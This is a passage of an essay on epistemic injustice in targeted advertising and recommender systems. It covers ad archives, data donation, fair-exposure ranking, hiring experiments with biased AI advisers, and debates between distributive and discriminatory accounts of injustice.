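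According to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026), the Commission expects archives to help researchers, civil society groups, journalists and national authorities. This seems realistic, because an ordinary user would need to suspect that she was missing something and know what to search for. Archives can help her mainly through experts, who might tell her what they found.

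Archives also record each ad separately. In the two-job example, the archive would show that each ad reached 500 women and 500 men, but not whether the same women saw both jobs or half saw only the low-paid one. To find out, a researcher would need to know which ads appeared in the same person's feed. Archives leave this out for good privacy reasons, but it is the part of a personal context that people would most need to compare.

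An archive also does not ensure that anyone will act on what it contains. Meta has a public Ad Library, yet on December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that the company had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam ads. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* says that millions of these ads generated billions of impressions in the EU.

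### Donating data

Data donation can supply some of the information that ad archives omit. Volunteers let researchers record what appears on their screens and provide basic facts about themselves. Researchers can then see which ads each person received and compare groups without publishing anyone's feed.

The Markup, an investigative news organisation, used this approach in its Citizen Browser project. It planned to pay a representative sample of internet users to install a custom browser that would record the ads and other content they saw. Milano and colleagues regard the project as a step towards a shared public forum, but report that Facebook moved to shut it down on privacy grounds. Researchers who depend on a platform's cooperation may lose access just as they begin to find problems.

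In most donation projects, researchers would still make the comparisons. A project could reduce fragmentation more directly by reporting back to its volunteers. It might tell the woman that 80% of the job ads she saw offered low pay, compared with 30% of those shown to men her age looking for similar work. She could learn this without first suspecting discrimination, and without the project identifying any of the men. The figures alone would not prove discrimination, but they would give her a reason to ask questions.

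### A civic model

Milano and colleagues want to give ordinary people a larger part in overseeing advertising. In what they call the monitoring model, each user deals separately with a central authority that watches for harmful ads. In their civic model, users and civil society groups can also see parts of other people's personal contexts, examine the authority's work, and help change the system. They argue that the civic model would uncover harms that a central authority would miss, let people look out for one another, and inform democratic debate.

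They suggest four ways to move towards it. Regulators could make targeting less precise, so that ads also reached some people outside the intended audience. They could limit the share of ads that platforms may target, or ban targeting altogether. They could also support new public forums, through projects such as Citizen Browser or regular statistics on how ads are distributed between groups. Milano and colleagues offer these as starting points, say that none would be enough alone, and do not test them.

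With less precise targeting, the teacher and the financial adviser could see these ads again. Suppose a platform had to show 5% of every campaign's impressions to randomly chosen adults. A fraudulent tax ad with 100,000 impressions would then appear 5,000 times outside its target audience. If one in 1,000 of those showings led to a complaint, the regulator would receive five. But honest advertisers would also have to pay to reach people who were unlikely to want their products. And the teacher might see nothing wrong with the fashion ad unless she knew it was aimed at teenagers.

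If targeted ads were banned, platforms could still match ads to the surrounding content, and people would still see different ads if that content were personalised. The EU already requires the largest platforms to offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling, and the EDPB says platforms should not nudge users towards the profiled version. People who choose the unprofiled option may see more of the same things as one another, but they still cannot see what everyone else receives.

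The civic model does not require most people to read notices or search archives. Complaints about printed ads came from a few people who knew enough to recognise a problem and cared enough to report it. A few could be enough online too, if they could see the ads and find out who else was seeing them.

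## Recommender systems: equal visibility, unequal credibility and access

Platforms choose which people to display as well as which ads. An employer looking for an engineer on a recruitment site sees a ranked list of candidates, a shopper sees a list of sellers, and a listener sees a list of musicians. The people listed need users to notice and believe them, and users need to find what they are looking for.

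### Sharing out attention

Most people start at the top of a list and stop when they find something suitable, so a place near the bottom is worth much less than one near the top. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, proposed rules for sharing out this attention fairly. They give each position a weight that represents the proportion of users who look at it. Researchers can estimate the weights by tracking people's eyes or by swapping items between positions, according to *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019). A common formula for the weight of position j is

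1 / log₂(1 + j)

which gives 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.50 for third and 0.36 for sixth.

A candidate's exposure is the weight of her position. If the system shows different employers different orders, her exposure is an average:

exposure = sum over all positions of (chance that she is in that position × weight of that position)

In Singh and Joachims's example, three men and three women apply for a software job. A candidate's relevance is the share of employers who would find that person suitable. It is 80%, 79% and 78% for the men and 77%, 76% and 75% for the women. If the system sorts the candidates by relevance, the men take the top three places, with an average exposure of 0.71. The women's average is 0.39, which is 45% less, although their relevance is only three points lower. (The paper gives the gap as 30%, but its weights produce the larger figure.)

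The system could equalise exposure by alternating men and women in every list, with a man first for half the employers and a woman first for the other half. Each group's average exposure would then be 0.55. Employers would lose very little. In an almost identical example, Singh and Joachims found that equal exposure reduced a standard measure of a ranking's usefulness by about 0.4%. The loss would be much greater if hardly any employers found the women suitable.

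No single list can treat two equally good candidates alike, since one has to come first. *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) therefore judges fairness over a series of rankings.

Singh and Joachims also describe a rule that makes each group's exposure proportional to its relevance, which protects employers from long lists of unsuitable candidates. But some of the employers whose opinions determine relevance may be prejudiced. Suppose 80% of employers would consider a man with a certain CV, but only 60% would consider a woman with the same CV, because some do not believe what she says about her experience. The rule would give women 25% less exposure. Women would also get 25% less interest from the employers who saw them, so they would receive about 44% fewer responses than men. With equal exposure, they would receive 25% fewer.

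Singh and Joachims acknowledge in a footnote that the men's small lead in their example might come from bias among 3% of employers, but set that problem aside. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that a later method also uses merit scores as given, without trying to correct errors in them.

*Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022) replaces exposure with impact, meaning what a candidate gains from the ranking, and tests whether any candidate would gain more from another's positions. This test amounts to equal exposure if impact depends only on position, but experiments on hiring suggest that impact depends on much more than position.

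### What employers do with a fair ranking

In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) asked 1,079 people in the United States to act as employers. They used real records from TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help with odd jobs, and gave the workers new names. Each participant saw three lists, each with seven men and three women, and chose four workers from each list in order of preference. The jobs were helping someone move house, staffing an event and shopping. Participants could see each worker's number of completed jobs, percentage of positive reviews and reliability score.

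Some participants saw the workers in TaskRabbit's own order, some in a random order and some in a fair order produced by a method LinkedIn had tested. The fair order put the women second, fourth and sixth. Under the weights above, women's exposure then averaged 0.47 and men's 0.45. In one of TaskRabbit's own lists, the women came eighth, ninth and tenth, and the averages were 0.30 for women and 0.52 for men.

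| Job | Women's share of first choices, TaskRabbit's order | Women's share of first choices, fair order |
|---|---|---|
| Moving house | 10.3% | 27.7% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 28.7% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 27.8% |

The fair order brought women's share of first choices close to their 30% share of the list. It had less effect on their share of all four choices combined, which rose from 23.3% to 28.5% for moving house.

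The averages combine three lists with very different results. On one, the women's records were at least as good as most of the men's, and women received 61% of first choices for moving house under the fair order. On another, no woman had completed a job and a few men had completed one or two, and women received 8.5% of first choices for the same work, although their exposure was identical. Only about 60 people saw each combination of list, job and order, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance.

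An employer may reasonably prefer a worker with more experience, so to separate gender from experience, Sühr and colleagues repeated the experiment with the genders swapped and every record unchanged. Choosing four of the ten workers at random would select an average of 1.2 from the minority of three. When the three were women, participants picked an average of 1.06 of them for moving house and 1.24 for event staffing. When the three were men, the averages were 1.16 and 1.06. With the same records, women were picked less often than men for moving house and more often for event staffing.

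In the experiment, a high position also looked like an endorsement, because the researchers told participants that an algorithm had ranked the workers using full résumés that participants could not see. All ten workers fitted on one screen, so some of the benefit to women probably came from this apparent endorsement and not only from the attention that a high position attracts.

### Where balanced lists worked

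In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied lists of job candidates with different proportions of women. More than 4,900 people each read eight fictional candidates' profiles and ranked the four they would recommend to a friend. The researchers randomly gave each profile a woman's or a man's name and pronouns, so qualifications could not explain a preference for one sex. For each of 14 professions, 100 people saw a list of four women and four men. Without bias, half of the candidates they chose would be women.

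| Profession | Women in the real workforce | Women among those chosen from a balanced list | Clear sign of bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber | 3.5% | 50% | No |
| Orthopaedic surgeon | 5.3% | 47% | No |
| Software engineer | 19.3% | 53% | No |
| Urologist | 8.7% | 47% | Yes, slightly towards men |
| Dermatologist | 48.9% | 45% | Yes, slightly towards men |
| Nanny | 94.0% | 58% | Yes, towards women |
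| Obstetrician-gynaecologist | 57.0% | 60% | Yes, towards women |

Urologists and orthopaedic surgeons have the same average but different results on the statistical test, which also depends on how the choices were spread. Six people chose no female urologists, when only one or two people would be expected to do so by chance.

Balanced lists produced no clear bias in ten of the 14 professions, including some in which women are very rare. This suggests that employers sometimes choose few women mainly because they see few. With only 100 people per list, though, a preference of three or four percentage points could easily go undetected. A recruiter would also struggle to find enough female plumbers to fill half of every list.

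For nannies and gynaecologists, participants preferred women whether women made up a quarter, half or three-quarters of the list, and this preference came mainly from female participants. In some other professions, female and male participants had opposite preferences that cancelled out, so a candidate's chances could depend on who read her profile even when the overall result looked fair.

### When an AI system gives advice

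More recent studies have added an AI adviser. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI systems, some of which were racially biased. People who worked without AI, or with a neutral system, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates, as HR Dive reports. Those who worked with a moderately biased system followed its preferences, whichever group it favoured. When the bias was severe, people followed the system only slightly less. According to *BiasLab* (2026), people chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time.

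Since people without AI showed no overall preference, the recommendations must have created one. A platform could therefore display two groups equally and still damage one group's chances by recommending its members less favorably. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that people do not spot and correct such bias well enough for human review to be an adequate safeguard.

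Professional recruiters in Denmark did better. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 recruiting jobs at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal. When recruiters searched by themselves, they contacted women at 81% of the rate at which they contacted men. If they had simply contacted the AI system's top candidates, the figure would have been 70%. When they looked at the AI's suggestions and then searched for more candidates, it was 85%.

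These percentages compare all the women and men with CVs available on the site, whatever their qualifications, so a figure below 100% does not by itself prove unfairness. Recruiters also chose when to look at the suggestions, perhaps because some jobs were harder to fill, which may explain part of the difference. But they contacted a more balanced group than the system recommended, whereas Wilson's participants largely followed their systems' recommendations.

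One possible reason is that Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender. The recruiters could not easily favour or discount candidates for being women, though a CV may contain clues. The study is therefore useful evidence about how people work with AI, but not about how employers treat candidates whose sex or race they can see.

### Disbelief and ordinary discrimination

The hiring experiments recorded which candidates people chose, but not how credible people found them. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility, but an employer can discriminate against a candidate while believing everything on her CV.

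Suppose an engineer writes that she led a team of five. One employer assumes that she must have assisted the real leader, though he would have believed a man who wrote the same sentence. This is testimonial injustice. A second employer believes her but rejects her because he thinks his clients prefer dealing with men. This is sex discrimination rather than testimonial injustice, though it may harm her just as much. A third employer doubts her because the dates on her CV contradict each other, and he would doubt a man for the same reason, so he commits neither wrong.

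By this standard, the TaskRabbit experiment offers little evidence of testimonial injustice. The workers made no claims for participants to doubt, since their profiles contained only figures supplied by the site. Someone who passed over a woman for a moving job may have accepted her perfect reliability score but assumed she could not lift a sofa. Peng and colleagues' participants often said they expected a friend to prefer a female gynaecologist. They need not have doubted the male doctors' training, and many people would not consider a patient's preference wrong.

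In Sühr and colleagues' study, positive reviews improved women's chances of being hired more than men's, which hints that employers may want outside confirmation before trusting a woman. But completed jobs were associated with better chances for men and worse chances for women, which does not fit that explanation. With only nine women across the three lists, either pattern may be due to a few unusual profiles. Researchers could test this better by asking participants how much they believed each statement in a profile, as well as whom they would hire.

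Miragoli's *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice* (2024) describes a wrong that falls between these cases. Negasi, an imaginary asylum seeker, tells the truth and has the right credentials. An automated system recognises his application for what it is, but underrates his story and rejects it because of prejudice in its training data and its ignorance of how people like him express themselves. Miragoli calls this testimonial spurning, in which someone's words unjustly fail to have the effect they should.

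The idea helps with automated hiring, where it may be unclear whether software can believe or disbelieve anyone, but it needs limits. Almost every job applicant uses words to ask for something, so if every unjust refusal were spurning, all discrimination in hiring would be an epistemic wrong. Miragoli's case avoids this problem because the system's ignorance makes it misjudge what Negasi says, whereas the employer who thinks his clients prefer men has not misjudged anything the engineer said.

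The same distinction applies to sellers and musicians. A buyer who doubts a seller's description of a used phone because the seller has a foreign name commits a testimonial injustice, and may miss a good phone. A listener who skips a song after ten seconds usually hasn't disbelieved anyone, even if prejudice made him impatient. Equal exposure would give both the seller and the musician a chance, but only the seller would gain much from proof that the description was true.

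Distinguishing disbelief from other discrimination matters in practice because the two can need different remedies. If employers doubt women's accounts of their experience, a platform could verify qualifications and past jobs. Verification would not help when an employer believes a female engineer's account and rejects her anyway. Hiding names might help with both problems, but only until the interview.

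Disbelief can also harm people by making them doubt their own knowledge, as Stewart and colleagues note, following Fricker. On a recruitment site, the engineer may never find out that anybody disbelieved her. She sees only that no one has replied, and may conclude that her experience is worth less than she thought.

### A minimum for everyone who searches

Recommender systems can also fail their users. In *Fairness Vs. Personalization*, Chien and Danks (2023) assess these systems by their epistemic utility, meaning how much the information improves what someone knows, understands or believes. A woman who learns that she qualifies for a grant gains epistemic utility even if she never applies.

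Chien and Danks argue that parity between groups is a poor standard for personalised systems. Women do not all want the same information, and equal averages for women and men guarantee nothing to any particular woman. Dividing people more finely, for example by both race and sex, still treats each subgroup as uniform, and the subgroups soon become too small to study.

Grouping people by their search histories does not work much better. Someone may look up an argument because she believes it, wants to refute it or is helping her child with homework. Two people with identical histories may also search for different things later. And any rule that only compares people will miss a failure that affects everyone equally, such as a platform hiding a useful concept from all its users.

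The first of these arguments is weaker for jobs. A rule against showing women fewer engineering vacancies stops the platform from using their sex, or something closely related to it, to decide for them. The rule does not assume that all women want to be engineers. A minimum standard for individuals therefore seems more useful as an addition to group parity than as a replacement.

The minimum that Chien and Danks propose is called ε-equity. It limits the number of extra searches that anyone should need to reach any piece of content. Write h for a person's search history, c for a piece of content and θ for the lowest acceptable chance that the system will recommend it. The rule requires that, after at most ε more searches,

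P(c | h with the new searches added) ≥ θ

Suppose ε is 3 and θ is 10%. A man who has only searched for cats now wants toys for a Bengal dog and types "bengal toys". The chance that the system recommends dog toys starts at 1% and rises to 15% after he searches for dogs three times, so the system has met the standard for him and this content. If the chance had risen only to 6%, the system would have failed, even if every other user had the same trouble. Chien and Danks call the extreme case infinite personalisation, in which a person's past makes some content practically unreachable.

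Equal quality of results would be an impossible standard, because more information exists on some topics than on others. Equal speed might mean deliberately slowing down the easiest searches, which would be levelling down. A cap on the number of attempts avoids both problems, because it lets some people find things sooner as long as nobody has to try too many times.

### What the cap leaves out

The rule is easiest to satisfy for people who already know what they are looking for. The cat owner knows the word "dog", but Carmita Wood could not have searched for "sexual harassment" in 1974 because she did not have the term.

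Miragoli describes a similar hypothetical case, in which Irina, a girl at puberty, has feelings for other girls and turns to Google to understand them. The results mostly reflect heterosexual people's experience, and much of what she finds is sexualised. A helpful page may exist, and three well-chosen searches might bring it up, but she does not know what to search for.

Chien and Danks's definition does not specify which searches count. If any three searches will do, a platform could pass because Irina would find the page by typing its exact title. If the searches must be ones she might plausibly make in her own words, the rule becomes much more useful but also harder to check, because an auditor would have to find out how people in her situation describe it.

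Miragoli treats Irina's case partly as a zetetic injustice, the wrong of obstructing someone's inquiry. On this view, Irina is wronged when the search engine repeatedly steers her towards more common topics, whether or not she would have found an answer. A strength of the proposal is that a cap on plausible searches would directly limit this obstruction.

But people can reach a page without understanding it. If everyone can find a page about the grants within three searches, the system complies with ε-equity, even if women understand the page less often than men. Chien and Danks include understanding in their definition of epistemic utility, but say their rule concerns only access. They suggest that auditors measure utility more fully, using evidence such as how long people take and how frustrated they become. Someone who misreads a page may finish quickly and feel satisfied, so auditors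 would also have to ask what people had learned.

The cap also allows inequality below its limit. If women typically needed three searches to find the page and men needed one, the system would still comply. This may matter little to people looking for dog toys but more to people looking for medical help, some of whom will give up after the first search. Comparing groups would reveal the difference, which is another reason to keep group parity alongside the cap.

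Finally, the rule suits search engines better than advertising. People can refine a search, but they don't type queries to receive ads. A woman who cannot see the ads others are shown may have no reason to look for a vacancy. Chien and Danks suggest letting people reset their histories or adjust how far a system personalises its results. These controls would help the cat owner, who can see that something has gone wrong, more than the woman, who may not.

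### Can exposure wear down prejudice?

Someone might object that this argument underrates exposure. Employers who regularly see good female engineers near the top of their lists may come to expect them and stop doubting what they say. Stewart and colleagues argue that a lack of exposure to other people's lives deepens ignorance about them. Singh and Joachims cite research in which biased image search results affected people's beliefs about occupations, so fairer displays might correct such beliefs.

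The hiring experiments cannot test this, because each participant took part only once, but they suggest that more exposure will not always help. Male participants in Peng and colleagues' study showed no clear bias in choosing dermatologists from balanced lists, but favoured men when three-quarters of the candidates were women. Some people may resist a list that looks too different from what they want.

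Kaya and Bogers followed recruiters for 27 months, from April 2023 to July 2025. The balance between female and male candidates improved significantly among recruiters who checked the AI's suggestions, but not among those who ignored them. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters gradually learned the system's strengths and weaknesses. Fading prejudice against women is an unlikely explanation, since the site hid candidates' gender throughout. The system's top suggestions also became more balanced, although nobody retrained it, so the mix of CVs on the site may have changed.

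Exposure could also help without changing anyone's mind. On the TaskRabbit list where no woman had completed a job, the fair order raised women's share of first choices for event staffing from 5% to 16%. If these had been real jobs, more women would have finished one, and the next employer would have seen a worker with a record. It is unclear how much that record would help a woman, because in the experiment completed jobs were associated with a better chance of being chosen only for men. The process could also hurt workers if customers' ratings are prejudiced. Sühr and colleagues cite earlier research that found worse ratings for Black workers on TaskRabbit and Fiverr, another freelancing site.

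A platform could test whether exposure reduces prejudice by randomly giving some employers balanced lists for a year and others its usual lists. It could then show both groups the same new candidates, with identical work records, and ask how much they believed each candidate's claims. If the employers who had seen balanced lists trusted women more, the difference could not be due to the women's records, so exposure would have changed what employers believed.

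## Is understanding just another good to distribute?

A defender of distributive fairness could accept that people misread ads and disbelieve job candidates, and still see no need to look beyond distribution. In the grants example, 160 women and 280 men understood the ad, so understanding, which is worth having, was unequally shared. Perhaps regulators have counted the wrong good, and should make platforms distribute understanding fairly instead of impressions.

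If so, better measurement could in principle solve the whole problem. If not, some of the harm will remain however carefully anyone counts.

### Coady and Fricker on unfair shares

David Coady defends a general version of this view. When Fricker first wrote about epistemic injustice, she set aside unfair access to goods such as information and education. Aidan McGlynn's *Epistemic Injustice: Phenomena and Theories* quotes her remark that it seemed "largely incidental" that these goods were epistemic. If so, a person who lacks information has much the same complaint as a person who lacks housing. Coady replied that it is not incidental. Fricker conceded the point, and now calls testimonial and hermeneutical injustice discriminatory to distinguish them from the distributive kind.

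In *Epistemic injustice as distributive injustice* (2017), Coady argues that every form of epistemic injustice Fricker describes is a distributive injustice, or at least that we can usefully treat it as one. On this reading, Tom Robinson received less than his fair share of credibility, and Carmita Wood had less than her fair share of the power to decide what her society had words for.

Fricker points out that credibility is not generally scarce, which matters because questions about fair shares arise mainly when something is scarce. But her own main example, Robinson's trial, looks like an exception. She calls it a zero-sum contest because the jury could not believe both him and his accuser. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) argues that credibility can be finite, and that people can be wronged by an excess of it as well as a deficit. According to *Scarcity in the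 Credibility Economy*, whether credibility is scarce depends on which of two notions of credibility we mean.

Ad delivery raises a question about fair shares even when everyone could have what the ad offers. One woman learning the term "sexual harassment" doesn't stop anyone else from learning it, but the space on her screen is scarce because the platform can fill it with only one ad at a time.

Fricker's other argument is harder to answer. In *Towards a Capabilities-Based Conception of Distributive Epistemic Justice*, Mudd and Bobadilla quote a 2008 paper in which she says that patterns of distribution can reflect discrimination, but only "after the fact". Suppose jurors give two truthful witnesses equally little credibility, one because of a clerical error in the file and the other because he is Black. Only the second witness has suffered a testimonial injustice, but we cannot tell that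 from the size of the credibility shortfall, which is the same for both.

Fricker objected to discussing social justice only in terms of distribution. More recently, Fricker has said that the distinction between distributive and discriminatory epistemic injustice is neither deep nor exclusive. Most cases of one have aspects of the other, and an unfair share is often the cause or the result of discrimination.

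Fricker and Coady could therefore agree about most of the facts in any particular case. The label doesn't determine the remedy either. Fricker discusses an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in which officials keep calling the same white men as expert witnesses because nobody has updated the list for years. Fricker counts this as testimonial injustice, yet the officials could do much to end it by adding names to the list.

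### Could the platform fix it by showing the ads to different people?

Asking what would remove a harm is more useful than asking which kind of injustice it is. Suppose the platform can change only who sees which ads. The words and pictures in each ad stay the same, and so does the social setting, including the laws, the schools, the clinics and the concepts people have available. If the platform could still remove the harm, some rule about exposure might be enough. Otherwise no such rule would be, however it defined a fair share.

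A city health department might advertise free blood pressure checks and explain in the ad that high blood pressure usually has no symptoms. Suppose the platform shows the ad to 600 of the 1,000 adults in a northern district but only 50 of the 1,000 in a southern one, where people click less on health ads. With the same 650 impressions, it could reach 325 people in each district. The 275 additional people reached in the south would then have the information they lacked, provided they understood it. A fairer distribution would remove much of this harm, though the platform would need more impressions to avoid leaving some northerners uninformed.

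People in the southern district may know about the offer of a blood pressure check and still be unable to use it if the only clinic is two bus rides away. But that is a shortage of health care, which the platform did not cause and cannot fix by redistributing ads.

But a concept that no one has yet cannot be distributed. In 1974, no ad contained the words Carmita Wood needed, "sexual harassment." If an ad platform had existed, it could have changed who saw every ad in the country without giving her those words. At best, an ad for Lin Farley's group might have brought the women together earlier, and they might have found the words sooner.

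Once they had a name and an event to advertise, wider ad delivery could have spread the concept to other women, but it could not have made employers or courts accept it. Edenberg and Wood recount that the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon's arguments led the Supreme Court to recognise sexual harassment as a form of employment discrimination in 1986, eleven years after the speak-out.

Naming one experience would not prevent the next gap either. Fricker thinks it would take enough general social equality to keep new gaps from opening as power shifts, which is far more than anyone could require of an advertising system.

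Suppose an ad for burglar alarms shows the burglar as a young Black man. If the platform shows the ad to equal shares of Black and white people, it insults some viewers and encourages others to see Black men as criminals. If the platform shows it only to white people, fewer of the people it demeans will see it, but a shop assistant who has seen it may still follow around a Black man who hasn't. If the platform shows it only to Black people, every viewer belongs to the group it insults.

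The platform could remove the harm by showing the ad to nobody, which would also satisfy parity of exposure. But parity is no reason to prefer this to showing the ad to everyone, which would satisfy it too. The reason is the ad's picture, which the company could replace while still advertising its alarms to the same audience.

### Sharing out abilities instead

A defender of distribution has a good reply to the first two cases. Mudd and Bobadilla agree that justice is partly about distribution, but they think most accounts are wrong to focus on distributing resources, such as information or internet access. They would instead distribute capabilities, which are people's real freedoms to do what they have reason to value. A resource such as a library does little for someone who cannot read or never has a free afternoon.

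They would guarantee everyone a minimum level of the capabilities needed to act as a knower, and let each public decide through open discussion what that minimum includes. One of these capabilities, which they call epistemic retrieval, is the ability to draw on what a society knows. It includes seeking information, interpreting it, and judging which sources to trust. A woman who sees the grants ad and does not realise that it applies to her has the resource, but circumstances have kept her from benefiting.

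This approach also covers a case that Fricker's discriminatory kind of epistemic injustice leaves out. A company might run a disinformation campaign that misleads everyone about the risks of its product, without prejudice against any group. Even if no one's testimony was disbelieved, many people would be unfairly ignorant of something that matters to them. Mudd and Bobadilla count this as an epistemic injustice if it leaves people below the minimum, which seems right.

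Once everyone has reached the minimum level of understanding, however, Mudd and Bobadilla's principle gives no reason to object to inequality above it. They leave room for other principles that might give one.

This reply also supports platforms much less than the original objection did. If justice requires fair access to capabilities, the defender is right that distribution still matters. But choosing who sees an ad does not teach anyone to read or make an obscure ad clear. Those capabilities depend on schools, free time and how advertisers write. The defender has therefore given up the idea that a rule about ad delivery could secure distributive justice.

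### Wrongs that are not shortages

The alarm ad is harder to describe as a shortage of anything. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference*, first published in 1990, the political theorist Iris Marion Young (2011) challenges the habit of reducing social justice to distribution. She started from the demands of social movements, which included changes in who makes decisions, who does which work, and how a culture portrays people. According to the course page *Young on Justice*, she accepts that distribution is a useful way to think about economic justice, but argues that focusing on it alone can hide domination and oppression.

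Young thought it misleading to speak of distributing power or respect, because this makes them sound like possessions. Respect is a way people treat one another. If a shop assistant follows a Black customer around, the disrespect lies in how the assistant treats the customer, not in the customer having less of some good than white customers have.

Coady's defenders could reply that the customer still gets less respect than he is due. That accurately describes the result and may help in comparing how different groups fare. But the store would need to change how its staff behave, and it would be odd to say it had solved the problem if the assistant began following white customers too.

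Domination can persist even when the distribution is fair. *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) describes Keith Harris's idea of epistemic domination, in which one party can control what evidence another can get. Parents have this power over young children, and Harris does not think it wrong when the children benefit. A platform has some of this power over its users. If it starts showing the blood pressure ad fairly, people in the southern district gain the information, but they still depend on a decision they can neither see nor influence. This matters more when they have fewer alternatives, so it is a minor complaint for someone with a good doctor but a more serious one for someone who gets most of her health information from her phone.

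Anna Lauren Hoffmann made related criticisms of work on algorithms in *Where Fairness Fails* (2019). She argued that efforts to make algorithms fair had repeated three weaknesses of antidiscrimination thinking: they focus on individual bad actors, consider disadvantage along one line at a time, such as race or sex, and concentrate on a limited set of goods, such as rights, opportunities and resources. As a result, they do not address the hierarchy that makes some groups advantaged and others disadvantaged.

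Antidiscrimination rules miss the alarm ad for the first and last of these reasons. The company may have meant no harm, and nobody has lost a job, a flat or a loan. Hoffmann's criticism is a reason to add to these rules rather than drop them, because someone who never hears about a flat to let still needs a rule about opportunities, even if that rule leaves the hierarchy in place.

### Allocative and representational harm

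Researchers who study algorithms often describe this difference as one between allocative and representational harm. A system causes allocative harm when it withholds a resource or opportunity from someone because of their group. Edenberg and Wood give the example of a woman who receives a lower credit limit than her husband although they share a financial history. A system causes representational harm when it portrays a group in a way that reinforces the group's subordinate position. In one test, software translated "she is a doctor" and "he is a nurse" into a language without gendered pronouns and back, and produced "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse".

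Allocative harms are easier to count than representational harms because they happen in separate transactions, while representational harms build up slowly and affect people who had no dealings with the system. This helps explain why most technical measures of fairness, and most discrimination law, deal with allocative harms. The skewed blood pressure ad does allocative harm, and the alarm ad does representational harm. If a job ad pictures only men and the platform shows it mostly to men, it could do both.

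Edenberg and Wood argue that epistemic injustice underlies many representational harms. They begin with epistemic frameworks, the basic standards and assumptions through which people make sense of the world. These frameworks affect what people notice, which explanations they consider and which beliefs they treat as legitimate. Prejudice can become part of a framework and shape how people interpret new evidence. Someone who has absorbed the idea that Black men are dangerous may mistake a phone in a Black man's hand for a gun.

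This would explain why the harm is so persistent. Edenberg and Wood draw on the philosopher Kristie Dotson, who distinguishes a gap in a society's concepts from a system of thought that cannot account for some people's experience. People can fill a gap with a new word, but a system of thought is harder to change because those who hold it use it to judge the evidence against it. If the alarm company withdrew its ad, the assumption that made the picture seem natural would remain.

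The account is plausible, but Edenberg and Wood support it with examples, not measurements of how far pictures or search results change people's assumptions. The distribution of jobs also influences those assumptions. They note that women led only 15% of Fortune 500 companies in 2022, so an image search for chief executives that returned mostly men would be accurate. People may associate leadership with men partly because most of the leaders they see are men. If so, a fairer distribution of jobs would help correct the stereotype, and allocation would be a root cause too. Edenberg and Wood come close to saying this when they describe prejudice as underlying both kinds of harm.

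They also claim only that "many" representational harms are epistemic injustices. The qualification is needed because an insult can hurt someone even when nobody doubts their knowledge or honesty.

A demeaning portrayal also differs from a missing concept because it supplies a false idea rather than leaving a true one without words. Both may come from the same history of exclusion. But people who object to a demeaning ad can usually say what is wrong with it, as the critics of Sony's PlayStation billboard did, whereas Wood lacked the words to say what was wrong in her case.

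A demeaning portrayal has more in common with testimonial injustice. Fricker points out that hearers have to rely on stereotypes when they decide quickly whether to believe a stranger. This does no harm when the stereotype is reliable, but a prejudiced one leads them to trust the stranger too little. The alarm ad spreads a prejudiced stereotype, and a police officer who has absorbed its message may be slower to believe a Black man who reports a burglary. The company could help by changing the picture, but that would have done nothing for Wood, who needed other people to compare experiences with.

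### Are ads too trivial to matter?

This may seem a lot to expect of advertising. Most ads are for things like shoes and insurance, and hardly anyone looks to them for help in understanding life. A person who misreads an ad for trainers loses very little.

That is true of most ads, but not all. Wood's group chose the words "sexual harassment" to advertise an event. An ad for blood pressure checks can tell people something important about their bodies. Regulators could reasonably leave ads for trainers alone and concentrate on ads about health, work, money and legal rights.

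Stereotypes are different because even an ad for a trivial product can carry a serious one. A stereotype can have an effect without anyone's considered agreement. Fricker takes an example from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, in which Marge Sherwood rightly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé. Her fiancé's father dismisses her by saying, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." He may mean it kindly. Fricker adds that the stereotype could silence Marge even if she knew it was false. People who pay little attention to an ad may also be less likely to question what it assumes about women or Black men.

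One ad rarely does much by itself, but the effects may add up. Fricker describes a similar effect of undeserved credibility. A man from a ruling elite suffers no testimonial injustice when one listener trusts him too much, but if people flatter his judgment all his life, he may become so dogmatic that they have wronged him as a knower. In the same way, a thousand ads that picture women only in kitchens might narrow a girl's idea of her future.

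There is little evidence that advertising has effects this large. When researchers varied the gendered wording of a real job posting, women's likelihood of applying did not detectably change. The study tested only one posting, not the effect of seeing ads throughout childhood, but it is a reason to be cautious about blaming any particular ad for what people believe.

### Who is responsible?

A platform might say that it is the wrong target, because the advertiser chose the words and pictures, and society produced the stereotypes and the gaps. It might add that it merely delivered the message, as a postal service delivers letters.

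Unlike a postal service, however, an ad platform decides who receives a message by predicting who will respond to it. Edenberg and Wood point out that an employer may not know that the platform has skewed the audience for its job ad, and so cannot correct the skew. The platform is therefore often the only party able to correct harms that come from delivery. The advertiser is still responsible for its own choices. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for example, found reasonable cause to believe that several employers had broken the law by targeting Facebook job ads to exclude women or older people.

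The alarm company is the first to blame for its picture, but it needed help to spread it. In an example Fricker borrows from the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg, a university teacher's grades give her power over her students only because other people, such as employers, take the grades into account. Likewise, an advertiser can shape what people think only if somebody shows them the ad. Facebook reviews ads before running them, so it has a chance to refuse.

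The platform should refuse ads sparingly. A charity might use an ugly stereotype in an ad that attacks the stereotype, and a cautious moderator could easily block that ad along with the alarm company's. A duty to refuse clearly demeaning ads seems reasonable, but a duty to remove everything that might reinforce a stereotype would give the platform even more control over what people see.

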